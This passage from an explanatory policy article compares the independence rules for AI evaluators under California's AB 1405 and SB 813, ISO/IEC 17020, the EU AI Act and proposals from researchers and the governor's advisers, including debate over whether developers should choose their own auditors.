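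Auditors also leave to work for developers. An earlier version of the bill barred an auditor from joining a developer within 12 months of auditing it. The final text forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an evaluator could apply as soon as that work ends. This still goes further than the three ISO standards, which cover the prospect of a job only through the general risk analysis.

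The law treats certified public accountants and their firms as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Two auditors competing for the same work may therefore have to follow different independence rules.

### Advice on fixes, and who receives the report

In California, an auditor's report must describe, "if appropriate", measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. If the developer follows this advice, the same auditor may have to judge the result a year later. An ISO inspection body that gave such advice could lose its Type A status.

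The ban on self-review probably doesn't prevent an auditor from recommending a fix and later auditing the result, because describing a measure in one sentence isn't materially designing it. An auditor that wrote the code for a fix would break the ban. Because the requirement to recommend fixes applies only "if appropriate", a cautious auditor could argue that a recommendation is inappropriate when it expects to audit the result. The requirement does make the report more useful to the developer, and a small company may have nobody else to ask.

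Under AB 1405, the auditor's report goes to the developer. AB 1405 gives the auditor no right to publish the report and does not require the developer to publish it. Under ISO/IEC 17020, the client also normally controls publication. AB 1405 requires the report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor, which would help outsiders judge an embedded evaluation if they could read the report.

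The auditor must keep its evidence for at least ten years, while NATA normally requires inspection bodies to keep theirs for four. It may not stop its employees from reporting its violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or punish them for doing so. This protection is a useful addition to the ISO approach, because an employee who has watched a manager soften a finding knows more than an assessor could learn from the files.

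### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 offers a higher credential to auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary, flexible framework. The Government Operations Agency must write the detailed criteria, and the executive order moved its deadline from January 2028 to May 2027.

The law lists the minimum that the agency must consider. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO should identify and manage its conflicts of interest, which is close to the ISO duty to analyse risks to impartiality. The IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The pay rule in ISO/IEC 17020 concerns inspectors' own pay, so SB 813 adds a restriction on the contract between the IVO and the company. Neither rule prevents a developer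 from rewarding a lenient evaluator with another contract.

An IVO should also have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. If relying on the developer for access counts as operational dependence, the state could hardly credential embedded evaluators. Otherwise, the criterion has the same gap as a narrow reading of Annex A. The agency could avoid the problem by specifying which kinds of access an IVO may accept and on what terms.

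Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what it removed and why. ISO/IEC 17020 has no equivalent requirement to disclose funding. The yearly report does not cover what the IVO found at any developer.

The agency must also convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help write the criteria. SB 813 has no rule like the one in ISO/IEC 17065 that stops any single interest from predominating on an impartiality committee, so developers could end up with a large say in what counts as an independent evaluator.

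Developers also have a reason to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A developer that mainly wants protection in court may prefer an auditor who is quick and agreeable.

### What the governor's experts recommended

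In the executive order, Newsom asked for advice on stronger measures, including whether frontier developers should have to host an IVO in their laboratories, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. He released the resulting report on 18 November. Its expert advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These requirements would replace a voluntary system. The state could also order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement does not list on-site evaluators among the main proposals.

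CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors itself, so that developers no longer chose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers.

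State assignment of auditors is the recommendation with the best evidence, because random assignment was part of the package that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, but the experts only ask the state to consider it. They also suggest a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing, which implies that developers would still pay the auditors. California would also need something like Gujarat's fixed fee, paid from a central pool, or a developer could still bargain over the price with the auditor the state assigned.

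All of this needs new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, which are easier to explain to voters than a method of assigning auditors.

### The European Union's rules

The independence rules in the EU AI Act (2024) are closer to Type A. Under the Act, certain high-risk AI systems are examined by notified bodies, which are organisations that member states designate to assess products. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors, and other operators with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the Act specifically names consultancy as an activity that can conflict with their independence.

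The Act makes an exception for systems that a notified body needs for its operations, much like the note in the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020. These rules do not determine who may evaluate a frontier model, because notified bodies assess high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for those models in 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to let independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. Under the code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. California's criteria are similar but omit "financial" from this list, and instead require that financial relationships not affect the IVO's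 judgement. An evaluator that depends on one developer's fees would therefore find it harder to qualify as independent under the EU code.

### What researchers and evaluators have asked for

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that goes further than any of these laws on publication and access. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, they urged leading AI companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. They also want each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff.

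The request for several groups could strengthen impartiality. If two groups study the same model and only one reports a serious flaw, the other has to explain why it missed the flaw. An evaluator who expects that comparison has less reason to soften a finding, like an auditor in Gujarat who expected a re-check. The effect would be weaker if the developer chose both groups, since both would want to be chosen again. Each additional group also increases the risk of a leak.

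METR's October proposal addresses much the same problem through private staff interviews and openness about redactions. Brundage and colleagues had covered more of the commercial side in January, with proposals on disclosure, standard contract terms, cooling-off periods, payment models and an accreditation programme for auditors. Standard terms would especially help small evaluators, because a group of ten people negotiating alone with OpenAI has little chance of improving a contract.

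Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want developers to give them access again. Pooled funding would not remove this pressure, because developers could still refuse evaluators access.

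### The rules side by side

| Matter | ISO/IEC 17020:2026 | AB 1405 | SB 813 criteria for IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks to impartiality | Ongoing duty | No separate duty | Identify and manage conflicts |
| Payment by the developer | Allowed | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, whatever the result |
| Outside business with the developer | Rules out Type A if it involves making, supplying or maintaining models; a non-A body may keep it | Barred if it would reasonably impair objectivity | Must not affect judgement |
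| Reviewing one's own work | Barred for the individual, with an exception if a scheme allows it | Barred for the whole firm | No specific rule |
| Jobs with the developer | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit; 12-month gap for former employees | No specific rule |
| Choice of evaluator | Usually the client | Developer | Developer |
| Publication of findings | Client decides, unless the law requires it | Report goes to the developer | No right to publish |
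| Gaps in access | Must not make the results invalid | Auditor must describe them in the report | No specific rule |
| Outside check on the evaluator | Assessment before and after accreditation | Complaints and investigations | Application, with possible suspension |

California's laws are stricter than ISO/IEC 17020 on outside business because they can bar an evaluator that ISO would only classify as something other than Type A. ISO is stricter on oversight because an accreditation body examines the evaluator even if no one complains. California's laws have so far added almost nothing on choice and publication, the two matters that evaluators complain about most.

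SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable, so the agency could accept accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020 as evidence that an IVO manages its conflicts of interest. The agency would still have to add its own rules on access and publication.

### Whether any AI evaluator is accredited

No frontier AI evaluator appears to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 or ISO/IEC 17020 for evaluating models. California's register should make this easier to check, because auditors have to list their accreditations. Accreditation is difficult partly because it covers a defined scope of work, and evaluators change their methods with almost every new model. An accreditation body would also have to find assessors who understand the work and don't have close ties to the few organisations that do it.

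Accreditation does exist in a neighbouring field that is easily confused with AI evaluation, the certification of AI management systems. These systems are the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. Certification bodies audit companies against the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, and accreditation bodies assess those certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to these certifiers.

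In September 2025 UKAS was developing its accreditation for this work. Seven certification bodies, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, were close to finishing the process, and 12 more had started. UKAS assessors were watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a developer manages its AI work, not what its models can do. An auditor might confirm that the developer has a procedure for testing its safeguards, that a named manager is responsible for it and that staff follow it. The certificate would still be accurate even if METR or Apollo could break those safeguards within an hour.

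The distinction could matter in California. SB 813 requires the agency to accept earlier audits where they meet its requirements, and Mondaq names ISO/IEC 42001 audits as candidates. Somebody would first have to identify what those audits leave out. If the agency accepted them too readily, a developer could cite an audit of its management system in court, where a judge might expect an examination of the model.

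### The dispute over a market of auditors

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, doubts that licensed auditors will protect anyone if developers can choose among them. He criticises a model associated with Fathom and, in an earlier form, with Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under this model, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses IVOs, which can lose their licences if they fail to secure those outcomes. Developers that opt in get partial protection from liability.

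Scholl compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government recognition, as IVOs would. An agency that insisted on honest ratings would have lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

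The delay alone weakens a penalty considerably. For an auditor that discounts future losses by 10% a year, a loss L that arrives in ten years counts today as:

L ÷ 1.1^10 ≈ 0.39 × L

Even if the auditor were certain to lose a licence worth $10 million, that prospect would then deter it about as much as an immediate fine of $3.9 million. A failure in AI evaluation might come to light in less than ten years, but a rare catastrophe could take longer, or never occur despite poor audits.

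Scholl adds that customers may not demand strict audits either. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code, but some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly tested model with more features, because other people would bear much of the harm. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law.

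Supporters of licensed verification expect competition to improve the science of measuring AI safety, and the risk of losing their licence to keep IVOs honest. Andrew Freedman of Fathom also argues that IVOs would keep technical findings separate from political choices. Bauer-Kahan told CBS News, in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". Scholl could agree with her and still object to letting industry choose who evaluates it.

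The November recommendations, on which Hadfield advised, partly address Scholl's objection. The state could revoke an IVO's licence for lack of independence without waiting for a disaster, and might assign evaluators itself. Scholl had already argued that assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation, because an IVO would get the same work however good its methods were.

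Gujarat's accuracy bonus gave auditors a reason to do good work even though they could not compete for clients. California could similarly give more assignments to IVOs whose findings a second evaluator confirms. This would require a second evaluator with equally good access to the model, and some protection against both missing the same flaw. The state would also have to pay for the re-checks, and could use the surcharge on auditors' fees if it did not spend all of that money on public computing.
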